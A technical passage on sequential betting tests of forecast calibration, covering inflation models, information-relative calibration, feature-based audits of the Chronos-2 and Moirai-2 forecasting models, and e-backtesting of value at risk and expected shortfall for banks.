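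The factor model failed at different times and in different ways. Its one-month forecasts for the United States were too wide in the 1990s, when the sceptic's wealth rose, and too narrow in the early 2000s. As at Schwerin, she lost money after the change, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the PIT histogram. For the same model in the Euro Area, her wealth stayed near 1 for most of the period and began to rise sharply only in late 2022. (The table in the study gives a p-value of 0.097 for the factor model in the United States, though its text says 0.97. Neither is below 0.05.)

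The simple models did better, though not in every case. For Switzerland, the no-change and ARIMA forecasts produced almost no evidence against calibration at any horizon. The forecast based on the 20-month mean failed the calibration test at one month in all three economies. The random forest's one-month forecasts were too wide, but its forecasts were better calibrated at longer horizons, where it was also among the most accurate models.

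Since the study ran 108 tests (nine models, three economies and four horizons), some moderately large values could be due to chance. Keeping the probability of any false rejection at 5% across all of them would require a wealth of 2,160 in a one-month test. The vector autoregressions exceed this in every economy under the Normal–Wishart prior, but the no-change forecasts do not, and neither does the ARIMA model in the Euro Area. The forecasts are also simulated from data as published in 2025, so some may use figures revised after the forecast date.

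Some of the low results are misleading. For the 20-member ensemble in the Euro Area, 46% of the one-month outcomes had the lowest or highest rank, compared with about 10% for a calibrated ensemble. The sceptic's wealth still never rose above 1, probably because she fitted her first bets to ten untypical ranks and soon lost most of her money.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test becomes unreliable at longer horizons because it assumes independent PITs, and those of overlapping forecasts are dependent. It rejected the twelve-month no-change forecasts for the United States with a p-value of 0.003, while the sceptic's average peaked at 40, well below the required 135. The forecasts may have a real fault that the sceptic missed, or the rejection may be due to dependence rather than miscalibration.

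The sceptic also had very few opportunities to bet. In the Euro Area there were 164 twelve-month forecasts, or 13 or 14 per account. Grob and colleagues set the first ten e-values of each account to 1, which leaves three or four bets per account and 44 in total. The first bet is on inflation in September 2021. The flat line before that date therefore gives no information about calibration, and nearly all the evidence comes from the surge and its aftermath. That evidence was enough to reject the vector autoregressions, whose average reached between $10^{52}$ and $10^{78}$. The random forest, at 1.3, and the 20-month mean, at 5, were not rejected, but with so few bets the test was unlikely to reject them unless their errors were extreme.

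Much of this shortage is avoidable. Arnold and colleagues and Grob and colleagues both estimate the density separately for each account, from that account's own outcomes. Validity doesn't require this, because calibration at lag $h$ means that each PIT is uniform given *all* the PITs known when the forecaster issued the forecast. The sceptic can therefore fit one density to all of them and use it in every account, while keeping each account's money separate. With the same warm-up of ten outcomes, she could have placed 143 bets in the Euro Area instead of 44, starting with inflation in June 2013. Ten overlapping months contain little more information than a single one, so she should stake cautiously at first or wait longer. If she had waited for three years of outcomes, she could still have placed 117 bets.

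## Calibration relative to what the evaluator can see

An evaluator with a barometer can refute a constant 30% rain forecast that an evaluator without one cannot. The hypotheses for quantile forecasts have so far conditioned on $\mathcal F_{t-1}$, everything known before the outcome. In practice, the evaluator often knows less than the forecaster. A wholesaler who checks a retailer's demand forecasts may see total sales and past errors, but not the retailer's calendar of promotions. Antonov and colleagues define calibration relative to what the evaluator knows, and they use exactly that information to bet.

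The idea that a verdict on calibration depends on the available information is older. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) gives an example in which the outcome is normal with mean zero and a variance that changes at random. One forecaster knows the current variance and forecasts that normal distribution. Another knows only a parameter that governs how the variance is drawn, and forecasts the Student $t$ distribution that results from averaging over the variance. Each forecast is ideal given what its forecaster knows, but only the normal forecast is ideal given what both know.

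### A hypothesis for each evaluator

Let $x_t$ be a forecast of the $\tau$-quantile and let

$$Z_t=\mathbf 1\{Y_t\le x_t\}-\tau,$$

the identification function of the quantile (in this section $Z$ is not a PIT). Write $\mathcal H_{t-1}$ for what the evaluator knows just before outcome $t$, which is part of $\mathcal F_{t-1}$. The forecasts are calibrated relative to her information if

$$\mathbb E[Z_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]=0\quad\text{for every }t,$$

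so that, given what she knows, the outcome always has probability $\tau$ of being at or below the forecast.

Suppose that a colleague knows everything she knows and more, and call the colleague's information $\mathcal G_{t-1}$. If the forecasts are calibrated relative to $\mathcal G$, then

$$\mathbb E[Z_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[Z_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}\big]=0,$$

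and they are calibrated relative to $\mathcal H$ too. The converse fails, because errors that the colleague can tell apart may cancel in the evaluator's average. More information therefore makes the requirement stricter. If a poorly informed evaluator rejects, she has also refuted every stricter claim, while a rejection by her colleague leaves the weaker claim standing.

Antonov and colleagues use three levels of information: the record of past hits (a hit is an outcome at or below the forecast), that record plus one feature such as a promotion flag, and the record plus all available features. Even the lowest level has to include past hits, because otherwise the hypothesis would only require the right coverage on average, which products of bets cannot test. With a constant stake $\lambda$, the expected wealth after two rounds would be $1+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1,Z_2)$, which exceeds 1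 whenever hits tend to follow hits.

Dimitriadis and Puke note that a forecaster may never have had access to everything in $\mathcal F_{t-1}$, so a smaller information set is often more appropriate. They single out the forecast itself, which the forecaster certainly had and every evaluator can see. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, call conditioning on the forecast a good compromise for forecasts of a mean. A calibrated forecast that uses all relevant information equals the conditional mean, and one that uses none equals the overall mean, which is uninformative.

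### Why a coarse test stays blind

Suppose the forecasts are calibrated relative to $\mathcal H$ but not relative to $\mathcal G$. Whatever stake the evaluator derives from $\mathcal H_{t-1}$, her factor has a conditional mean of $1+\lambda_t\,\mathbb E[Z_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]=1$. Her wealth is a martingale, and by Ville's inequality it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

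$$\mathbb E[\log(1+\lambda_tZ_t)\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]\le\log 1=0,$$

and summing over the rounds gives $\mathbb E[\log W_T]\le0$ for every $T$. The forecasts are wrong, and she can no more expect to grow rich than if they were right. A cleverer betting rule doesn't help, because the argument covers every rule that uses only $\mathcal H$.

Suppose a shop runs a promotion on a random 40% of days. Its forecast of the 70% quantile of demand covers 55% of outcomes on promotion days and 80% on other days, so overall coverage is $0.4\times0.55+0.6\times0.8=0.70$, as stated. To a wholesaler without the promotion calendar, covered days look like heads in independent tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of heads, which is what a perfect forecaster would produce. An evaluator who has the calendar and knows the two coverage rates can increase her log wealth by about 0.035 per day on average, so she needs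 about 85 days to reach a wealth of 20.

### Stakes that depend on features

The evaluator collects what she knows about round $t$ in a vector of numbers $\phi_t$, whose entries might be a constant 1, a promotion flag, the price and the previous $Z$. Her stake is a weighted sum of these features, $\lambda_t=\langle\theta_t,\phi_t\rangle$, and her factor is

$$1+\langle\theta_t,\phi_t\rangle\,Z_t.$$

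With the features (1, promotion), the best weights in the shop example are about $(0.48,-1.19)$, so the stake is 0.48 on ordinary days and $-0.71$ on promotion days.

She doesn't know these weights, so she learns them from past rounds with the same online algorithms that learn a single stake. Both the weights and the features must be predictable, so she can use last week's number of customers as a feature but not today's, which nobody knows until the shop closes. The learned weights also help with diagnosis. Negative stakes gain when demand exceeds the forecast, so a large negative weight on promotions suggests that the forecasts don't rise enough on promotion days.

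### A bound on the time to detection

Casgrain and colleagues showed that a sceptic with sublinear regret eventually rejects if some constant stake makes steady gains, but they did not say when. Antonov and colleagues bound the expected time to rejection for feature-based stakes, without assuming independent or stationary outcomes.

They keep the weights small enough that the stake never exceeds ½ in size. Let $\delta_t=\mathbb E[Z_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}]$ be the true coverage given the features, minus $\tau$. For a fixed weight vector $\theta$, define the edge

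$$b_t(\theta)=\langle\theta,\phi_t\rangle\,\delta_t-\langle\theta,\phi_t\rangle^2.$$

This is a lower bound on the expected growth of log wealth in round $t$, because $\log(1+u)\ge u-u^2$ whenever $|u|\le\tfrac12$. The theorem makes two assumptions. Some fixed $\theta$ has an edge of at least $\kappa>0$ in every round from round $t_0$ on, and the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $r_T$. Let $n\ge t_0$ be the first round from which

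$$\log(1/\alpha)+2(t_0-1)+r_T\ \le\ \tfrac12\kappa T$$

holds for every $T\ge n$. If $N$ is the round in which the evaluator rejects, then

$$\mathbb E[N]\ \le\ n+\frac1{2\kappa^2}.$$

On the left side of the condition, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is the log wealth needed to reject, $2(t_0-1)$ allows for losses before the fault appears, and $r_T$ is the log wealth lost while learning the weights. The right side is half of the guaranteed gain $\kappa T$. The proof reserves the other half to offset unfavorable random fluctuations. These fluctuations form a martingale whose steps lie in an interval of length at most ½, so the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality shows that they cancel the reserved half by round $T$ with probability at most $e^{-2\kappa^2T}$. Summing these probabilities over all rounds from $n$ on gives at most $1/(2\kappa^2)$.

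The bound is very loose. In the shop example, stakes of $0.05$ on ordinary days and $-0.05$ on promotion days have edges of 0.0025 and 0.005 respectively, and no stake has a larger edge than 0.0025 on ordinary days, so $\kappa=0.0025$. Even with no loss from learning, $n$ is about 2,400 days and $1/(2\kappa^2)$ is 80,000 days, while an informed evaluator needs 85. Most of the excess comes from allowing for stakes of ½ when stakes of 0.05 are enough. Redoing the last step with 0.05 reduces the 80,000 to at most 800. So the theorem shows that detection happens in finite time and what delays it, but it is not useful for planning how long an audit should run.

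The theorem also requires an edge in every round, which is strict. If the forecasts are wrong only on Saturdays, the edge is zero on the other days and the theorem doesn't apply. Antonov and colleagues also prove a version that needs only a guaranteed total edge. If the total edge up to round $T$ exceeds $r_T+\log(1/\alpha)$ by $s$, the probability that the evaluator has not rejected by then is at most $e^{-8s^2/T}$.

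### Sticky coins and perfect forecasts

Their first experiment simulates only the hits, without a forecaster, with a two-state Markov chain that Peter Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier used in 2004 to study bank risk forecasts. Hits occur with long-run frequency $\tau$, and successive hit indicators have correlation $\rho$. For $\tau=0.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, the chance of a hit is 65% after a hit and 35% after a miss.

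For each combination of $\tau$ and $\rho$, Antonov and colleagues ran 50 records of 1,460 rounds and rejected when the wealth reached 100. In most combinations, neither a sceptic whose only feature was the constant 1 nor an e-backtest, a betting test from financial risk management, came close to rejecting. A sceptic who also used the previous $Z$ rejected quickly in most combinations. The best stake in this process is exactly linear in that feature, $\lambda_t=\rho Z_{t-1}/(\tau(1-\tau))$. In the example it is 0.6 after a hit and $-0.6$ after a miss, and the wealth reaches 100 after about 101 rounds.

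The sticky coin isn't quite a case of the blindness result, although Antonov and colleagues present it as one. By their definition, even the least informed sceptic has the record of past hits, and the sticky coin is miscalibrated relative to that record. She has the information she needs, but her betting rule ignores it. An evaluator with only the hit record can therefore gain power without collecting more data, by adding recent hits to her features.

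The other simulation checks for false alarms in 1,000 series of daily demand over 1,460 days. Mean demand depends on the weekday, season, promotions, price and a slowly drifting factor. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which varies more than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The forecaster states the true quantiles at 99 levels from 1% to 99%, so every rejection is a false alarm. The rejection rates stayed around the permitted 5% at all levels and for all sets of features.

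### Auditing Chronos-2 and Moirai-2

Antonov and colleagues then replaced the perfect forecaster with two time series foundation models, neural networks pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. Chronos-2, from Amazon, has 120 million parameters. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that the model had the best average accuracy on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. It accepts features whose future values are known, such as planned promotions. The tested version of Moirai-2, from Salesforce, has 11.4 million parameters. Both models output quantiles directly, Chronos-2 at 21 levels and Moirai-2 at nine.

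The models made one-day-ahead forecasts from the latest 365 observations. One data set contained 500 of the simulated series, with 1,095 forecasts each. The other contained daily sales from 1,115 stores of the German drugstore chain Rossmann between 2013 and 2015, with 182 to 549 forecasts per store and a median of 391. The Rossmann data had 13 features, including promotions, school holidays, the day of the week, and sales and customer numbers from one to four weeks earlier.

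The models also received all of these features as inputs, so missing information about a promotion cannot excuse predictable errors on promotion days. In this respect the audit is fair, unlike the use of the barometer to judge the 30% forecast.

| Forecaster and data | Constant stake learned from the hits | Stake that also uses one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, Rossmann | Rarely rejects at central levels | Rejects far more often, most of all with promotion or Saturday |
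| Chronos-2, simulated | Rejects far less often than with features | Rejects most often with promotion or price |
| Moirai-2, simulated | Rejects at most levels | Higher rates than for Chronos-2 with every feature |

Promotion, Saturday and price remained the strongest signals when the models had only 30, 90 or 180 observations. On the simulated series, Moirai-2 has the wrong coverage even on average, so the evaluator can detect this without features. For Chronos-2, the errors largely cancel on average, as in the shop example.

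The audit catches large errors, but a store that passes may still have errors of several percentage points because the records are short. At the median of 391 forecasts, a constant error in the coverage of a 50% quantile has to be about six points before the expected log wealth reaches $\log 20$, even if the sceptic knows the error from the start. If a store opens six days a week and its forecasts are wrong only on Saturdays, coverage on Saturdays has to be off by about 15 points. The rejection rates for Rossmann are also not comparable with those for the simulated series, which are almost three times as long.

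*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds the same kind of cancellation without a sequential test. It measures coverage error pooled over all forecasts, separately for each horizon, and separately for each horizon given the value of the stated quantile. Each error is at least as large as the one before it, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Across the models and data sets studied, pooled coverage often looked much better than conditional coverage.

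The study also tested isotonic recalibration, which corrects a model's quantiles with a curve fitted to past forecasts. When fitted to the earliest 20% of forecasts, it improved coverage by horizon in 62% of the combinations of model and data set, but standard corrections of this kind only partly removed the conditional errors. The shop's 70% quantile, for instance, already has the right coverage on average, so a correction based on average coverage at that level would leave it too low on promotion days and too high on other days.

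### Which features, and how many

An audit can find only faults that a weighted sum of the chosen features exposes. Suppose that half of all days have a promotion and, independently, half are warm. The forecasts are too low on warm promotion days and cold ordinary days, and too high by the same amount on the rest. No weighted sum of a constant, a promotion flag and a warmth flag can detect this fault, so the evaluator needs to include the product of the two flags as a feature. Antonov and colleagues leave bets that are not linear in the features to future work.

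If one learner handles $d$ features, its regret grows roughly like $d\log T$, so each extra feature adds to the losses it must recover before its wealth can grow. The evaluator can also use specialists that each bet on one feature, and average their wealth. If only one of the 18 specialists used for Rossmann succeeds, its wealth must reach 360 to bring the average to 20. Using the most successful specialist's wealth instead of the average is not valid. To identify the features that reveal miscalibration, the evaluator can test all 13 separately and require a wealth of 260 for each, which keeps the probability of any false rejection at most 5%.

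The same applies to the learner's settings. In the first version of their study, Antonov and colleagues chose the settings that rejected most often on the data being tested, which undermines the 5% reference line. The revised version uses one setting for the single-feature sceptics and averages the wealth over four settings for the sceptic with all features.

They also state that the average over specialists is valid if the forecasts are calibrated relative to each feature separately. This claim is too strong, for the reason Choe and Ramdas gave about evidence gathered with less information. Let $\tau=0.5$, and let a hit occur exactly when two fair coins match. Each of two specialists sees one coin, which does not help her predict a hit, and stakes 1 on a hit, so her factor is 1.5 if a hit occurs and 0.5 if not. An evaluator who sees both coins knows the result in advance. If she stops before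 a losing first round and otherwise stops after it, the expected value of her report is $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times1.5=1.25$, which exceeds 1. The average is valid only as a test of calibration relative to all the features together.

### Ties and several quantile levels

A test for exact coverage can reject a correct forecast when counts are small, as they are for a spare part that rarely sells. If daily sales follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 0.75 and dispersion parameter 15, the correct 60% quantile covers 82% of days, and a sceptic can reach a wealth of 20 against it in about 25 days. Antonov and colleagues simulated such low sales and found that this test raised too many false alarms, while the average of two one-sided processes stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate. Their main experiments used higher volumes, about 400 units a day in the simulated series.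 At those volumes no single sales figure has a probability above about 0.5%, so ties between sales and the forecast quantile hardly matter.

The audit handles one quantile level at a time. An evaluator with 21 levels for the same day cannot multiply their factors, because they are bets on the same outcome. She can average the 21 wealth processes, with a loss similar to that from using 18 specialists. If ties are negligible, she could also bet on all levels at once. The 21 quantiles of Chronos-2 divide the possible outcomes into 22 intervals, with stated probabilities from 1% at either end to 5% in the middle. She would assign her own probabilities to these intervals, possibly using the features, and divide her probability for the interval that occurs by the stated one. This ratio is a fair factor if all the quantiles are right. A rejection would be evidence against the set of quantiles as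 a whole but would not show which level is wrong.

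## Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks forecast a quantile of their own losses every trading day. The value at risk (VaR) at level $p$ is the $p$-quantile of the next day's loss, so at $p=0.99$ the loss should exceed it on one day in a hundred. The expected shortfall (ES) at level $p$ is the average of all the quantiles above that point:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\frac1{1-p}\int_p^1\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\,d\alpha.$$

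If the loss has a continuous distribution, the expected shortfall (ES) at level $p$ is the average loss on the worst fraction $1-p$ of days. Two portfolios can have the same value at risk (VaR) but very different ES, if one loses slightly more than the VaR on its bad days and the other loses twenty times as much. For this reason the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules on bank capital, replaced VaR with ES at the 97.5% level as its measure of market risk. For normally distributed losses, the 97.5% ES is almost the same as the 99% VaR, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations.

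### Why expected shortfall needs a companion

VaR is a quantile, so the earlier tests apply to it directly. ES has neither an identification function nor a strictly consistent score. At $p=0.9$, ES is the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. A portfolio that always loses 10 has an ES of 10, and so does one that loses 20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. If a fair coin chooses between the two, the loss is 20 with probability 2.5% and 10 with probability 50%, so the worst tenth averages $(2.5\times20+7.5\times10)/10=12.5$. The two distributions have the same ES but their mixture has a different one, which rules out both functions, as it did for the variance.

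A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2002 gets around this:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(X)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1{1-p}\,\mathbb E[(X-z)_+]\Big\},$$

where $(X-z)_+$ is the excess of the loss over $z$, or zero if there is none. The minimum is at $z=\mathrm{VaR}_p$. Once we know the VaR, then, ES is just a mean, the mean of $z+(X-z)_+/(1-p)$. That is why Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, could argue that ES can be backtested after all, as one half of a pair. For a stated VaR $z$ and a positive stated ES $r$, one score that works is

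$$\log r+\frac1r\Big(z+\frac{(x-z)_+}{1-p}\Big).$$

Whatever $r$ is, the expected score is smallest when $z$ is the VaR. It then equals $\log r+\mathrm{ES}_p/r$, which is smallest at $r=\mathrm{ES}_p$.

### Backtest e-statistics

A backtest compares past risk forecasts with the losses that followed. Regulators care only about understated risk, because it leaves a bank with too little capital. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) build this asymmetry into the e-value in *E-backtesting*, which appeared in *Management Science* in 2026.

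Let $r$ be the stated value of the risk measure and $z$ any companion forecast that the test needs. A backtest e-statistic is a non-negative function $e(x,r,z)$ of the loss and the forecasts with two properties:

- Its mean is at most 1 if $r$ is at least the true risk and $z$ is correct.
- Its mean exceeds 1 if $r$ is below the true risk, whatever $z$ is.

For VaR no companion is necessary, and the statistic is

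$$e(x,r)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{x>r\}}{1-p}.$$

If $r\ge\mathrm{VaR}_p$, the loss exceeds $r$ with probability at most $1-p$, so the statistic's mean is at most 1. If $r<\mathrm{VaR}_p$, that probability is above $1-p$ and the mean is above 1. At the 99% level, the statistic equals 100 on an exception (a day when the loss exceeds $r$) and 0 on other days.

For ES the companion is the VaR, and the statistic is

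$$e(x,r,z)=\frac{(x-z)_+}{(1-p)(r-z)},\qquad z<r.$$

It divides the actual excess over the VaR by the excess that the bank's two numbers imply. If $z$ is the true VaR, the formula for ES gives $\mathbb E[(X-z)_+]=(1-p)(\mathrm{ES}_p-z)$, so

$$\mathbb E[e(X,r,z)]=\frac{\mathrm{ES}_p-z}{r-z}\le1\quad\text{whenever } r\ge\mathrm{ES}_p.$$

Suppose instead that $r<\mathrm{ES}_p$. Because $\mathrm{ES}_p$ is the minimum over $z$ in the formula, $z+\mathbb E[(X-z)_+]/(1-p)\ge\mathrm{ES}_p$ for any $z<r$, even if $z$ is not the true value at risk. The mean of the e-value is therefore at least $(\mathrm{ES}_p-z)/(r-z)$, which exceeds 1.

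Each day the regulator bets a fraction $\lambda_t$ of her wealth, and her wealth is multiplied by $1-\lambda_t+\lambda_t\,e(L_t,r_t,z_t)$, where $L_t$ is the day's loss. If the forecasts are adequate every day, her wealth is a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies without a model of the losses.

### Eight days of losses

Suppose a bank reports a 90% VaR of 2 and an ES of 3 (in millions) every day, and the regulator always stakes 0.05. The statistic for a day with loss $x$ is then $10\,(x-2)_+$.

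| Day | Loss | Statistic | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 30 | 2.45 | 2.49 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.37 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 12 | 1.55 | 3.67 |

A regulator who tested only the VaR would have multiplied her e-value by 1.45 on each of days 3, 6 and 8, and would end with an e-value of 2.36. The factor is the same for a loss of 2.6 as for a loss of 5.

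With the same losses and the same stakes, other reports would have led to these results:

| Stated VaR | Stated ES | Wealth after 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 10.19 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.81 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.21 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 4.62 |

Raising the stated ES always lowers the statistic, so a bank can protect itself by being cautious, but it must then hold more capital. The regulator cannot penalize this caution through her stakes, because $\lambda_t$ is never negative and so she cannot bet on losses being smaller than forecast. For VaR, she could also test for overstatement by applying the statistic to $-L_t$. Wang and colleagues know of no such test for ES.

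### When the value at risk is wrong

In the last row of the table, the evidence against the bank grew even though it raised its VaR, which looks prudent. The gap between VaR and expected shortfall shrank, which reduced the excess that the bank claims to expect.

A bank that states its ES correctly can still fail the test if it misstates its VaR. The mean of the statistic is then above 1, because any $z$ other than the true VaR makes $z+\mathbb E[(X-z)_+]/(1-p)$ larger than ES. For normal losses at the 97.5% level and an exact ES, the mean is 1.22 if the VaR is 10% too high and 1.09 if it is 10% too low. If the bank states a VaR equal to its ES, any loss beyond that figure gives an infinite e-value.

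In practice, small errors in the VaR matter very little. If the VaR is 10% too high and the ES is right, the expected log wealth takes more than 15,000 trading days, about 60 years, to reach $\log20$, even with the best constant stake. If the ES is 10% too low and the VaR is right, about 500 days are enough. The problem becomes serious when the VaR forecast is close to the ES.

Wang and colleagues prove that the statistic keeps a mean of at most 1 when the VaR forecast $z$ is at least $\mathrm{VaR}_p$ and the gap between the two forecasts, $r-z$, is at least $\mathrm{ES}_p-\mathrm{VaR}_p$. A higher $z$ reduces the numerator, and a wider gap increases the denominator. A bank can therefore add the same amount to two correct forecasts, or raise them by the same percentage if both are positive, without pushing the mean above 1.

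If the bank reports no VaR, plugging in an estimate breaks the guarantee, for the reason just given. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, instead run a separate wealth process for every VaR path that a common family of volatility models allows, and report the smallest wealth. As in the test of whether a median lies in a range, this minimum is an e-process if one of the paths is right. The method needs an assumption about how the VaR moves and a small minimum gap between the reported ES and the VaR.

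### Which risk measures have such a statistic

The coin toss between two portfolios also shows that no backtest e-statistic exists for ES alone. With $r=10$, such a statistic would have a mean of at most 1 for each portfolio and hence for their mixture. But the mixture's ES is 12.5, which is above $r$, so the mean would have to exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If a risk measure rises when losses rise, can reach any higher value if losses are large enough, and has a backtest e-statistic without a companion, then the risk of a mixture of two distributions can never exceed the larger of their two risks. Any risk measure with such a statistic that also falls as the stated risk rises, as one would want, must give the mixture a risk between the two. Quantiles meet the condition, but ES fails it, as do nearly all the other "coherent" risk measures, the class favoured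 in risk management theory.

They also show that there is little choice of form. For VaR, every e-statistic is bounded by a mixture of 1 and the simple statistic, which is the identification bet for a quantile restricted to one direction. For the pair of ES and VaR, every backtest e-statistic that increases with the loss is bounded by the corresponding mixture of 1 and the ES statistic. The restriction to increasing statistics does exclude some others, though it is hard to see why a regulator would want a statistic that decreases as the loss grows.

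The same construction also applies outside banking. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) covers any risk measure that is the smallest expected value of some loss function $\ell(z,X)$, with the minimising $z$ as companion. If $\ell(z,x)$ has a lower bound $c(z)$ for all $x$, then $(\ell(z,x)-c(z))/(r-c(z))$ is a backtest e-statistic. For the variance, the loss is the squared error $(x-z)^2$, the companion is the mean and $c=0$, so the e-statistic is $(x-z)^2/r$.

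### Three ways of setting the stakes

The growth-optimal stake depends on the true distribution of the next loss, which the regulator does not know. Wang and colleagues propose three ways to choose a stake using only past data.

GREE (growth rate for empirical e-statistics) is follow-the-leader with a capped stake. The regulator uses the stake between 0 and ½ that would have earned the most on the past e-values $e(L_s,r_s,z_s)$.

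GREL (growth rate for empirical losses) replaces $(r_s,z_s)$ with today's forecast $(r_t,z_t)$, so it measures how today's forecast would have done against all the past losses. GREM (growth rate for empirical mixture) splits the starting money equally between GREE and GREL and never moves it between them. Under GREE and GREL, the regulator bets only when the past values of the statistic, computed with the forecasts that rule uses, average more than 1.

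Of the two basic rules, GREE does better when a bank's losses and forecasts grow together as its business grows, because old e-values remain comparable while old losses are of little use for judging today's forecast. GREL does better when losses are stable but forecasts fluctuate, because it raises the stake on days when the forecast is low.

The optimality theorem divides the cases in the same way. A rule is asymptotically optimal if its log wealth per day approaches that of someone who knows the true distributions. GREE is optimal if the e-values are independent and identically distributed and the forecasts are not random. GREL is optimal if the losses are independent and identically distributed and the forecasts either take finitely many values or converge. GREM is optimal whenever either of the others is, because its wealth is at least half of theirs, which lowers its log wealth per day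 by at most $\log 2$ divided by the number of days. Wang and colleagues concede that these conditions are probably unrealistic.

The theorem also assumes that the logarithm of the statistic has a finite mean, which is false for both the VaR and ES statistics because they are zero on most days. The argument still works with stakes capped at ½, as in all their experiments. The cap does not exclude the best stake for ES, since Wang and Yu prove that with a correct VaR this stake is always below $1-p$, or 0.025 at the 97.5% level.

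### Simulated banks

To see how quickly the method detects a bad model, Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of losses with changing volatility and skewed, heavy-tailed shocks. Forecasters refitted a model with the right structure to the last 500 days but assumed different shapes for the shocks. The regulator then used GREM to test their 97.5% ES forecasts for 500 days.

| Assumed shocks | Average ES forecast | Wealth reached 2 | Wealth reached 10 | Average days to 10, if reached |
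|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.91 | 99.3% | 88.3% | 247 |
| Student $t$ | 1.07 | 88.1% | 43.1% | 311 |
| Skewed $t$ (correct shape) | 1.36 | 18.8% | 0.8% | 251 |
| True model, nothing estimated | 1.34 | 11.9% | 0.5% | 300 |

The normal forecasts understate ES by about a third, and the test detects this in most runs. A smaller error is much harder to detect. When a forecaster with the true model reported an ES 10% too low, the wealth reached 10 in only 3.6% of runs.

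The thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 are lower than the 20 used so far. Wang and colleagues defend them as graded warnings, but a threshold of 2 allows a false alarm with probability up to 50%, so crossing it should lead to a phone call rather than a penalty.

They also checked how a standard test behaves when it is applied every day. With correct 99% VaR forecasts and a nominal level of 5%, the test raised a false alarm in 2.2% of runs within 1,000 days, 14.6% within 10,000 and 89.7% within 100,000. For GREM with a threshold of 10, the rates were 1.2%, 5.9% and 7.1%. Since 10,000 trading days are forty years, daily checking does this particular test little harm over the life of most models. The e-process has a firmer guarantee, but its practical advantage here is smaller than it appears from the 100,000-day rates.

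A test can detect faults sooner if it uses more information. In a simulation where the volatility process changed partway through, a monitoring method that used the bank's fitted volatility model detected the change more often than any of the three betting rules, and up to about 30 days earlier.

### The NASDAQ index, 2005 to 2021

Wang and colleagues took real losses from the daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite index from January 2005 to December 2021. The table gives the trading day on which GREM's wealth first reached each threshold, and the day on which the p-value of a standard test, recomputed daily, first fell below 5%.

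| ES forecast | Average forecast (%) | Wealth 2 | Wealth 5 | Wealth 10 | Standard test, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 2.68 | 540 | 610 | 713 | 756 |
| Student $t$ shocks | 3.00 | 540 | 933 | 1,381 | 1,354 |
| Skewed $t$ shocks | 3.20 | 540 | 2,639 | 2,889 | 2,677 |
| Skewed $t$, ES raised by 10% | 3.52 | never | never | never | 2,677 |
| Last 500 days' losses | 3.66 | 756 | 862 | 931 | not reported |

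Day 540 is in late February 2007, and day 713 falls around the start of November 2007, ten months before Lehman Brothers failed. At the threshold of 10, the e-process was no faster than the standard test overall. It was 43 days faster for the normal forecasts, but 27 days slower for Student $t$ and 212 days slower for skewed $t$. Its advantages are the early warnings and an error bound that holds under daily checking, whereas the standard test's nominal 5% error rate does not. The two methods disagree about the cautious forecasts in the fourth row. Wang and colleagues take the standard test's rejection as a sign that the test is invalid when repeated, but the true ES of the index is unknown, so one record cannot settle which method is right.

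Wang and Yu rebuilt the forecasts and ran GREM again, but reproduced only some of these detection days. For the forecasts based on the last 500 days' losses, they got nearly the same days (757, 877 and 934). For the normal and Student $t$ forecasts, the wealth reached 10 on day 541, instead of days 713 and 1,381. The likely cause is a difference in how the two studies fitted the volatility model, since the forecasts based on past losses need no fitted model. With Wang and Yu's own method, which ignores the bank's VaR, the wealth reached 10 on day 363 for both the normal and Student $t$ forecasts.

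### Counting exceptions

The Basel check on VaR is much simpler. The supervisor counts the exceptions to the 99% VaR over the last 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, where its capital requirement usually rises, and ten or more in the red zone.

With a correct VaR, a bank has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in any one window, and a 68% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate years. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank leaves the green zone in 56% of windows but reaches the red zone in only 3%. The count also excludes exceptions that are more than 250 days old.

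A regulator who bets on an exception rate of 2% doubles her wealth at each exception and loses about 1% of it on every other day. If she starts with one unit, after 250 days she holds 2.7 units with five exceptions, 22 with eight and 90 with ten, so over a single year her wealth and the zones give similar results. Unlike the zones, her wealth carries over into the next year. Against a bank with a true rate of 2%, her expected log wealth reaches $\log2$ after about 180 days and $\log20$ after about 765. Three years is a long wait, and such a bank will usually have entered the yellow zone earlier, but good banks enter it too.

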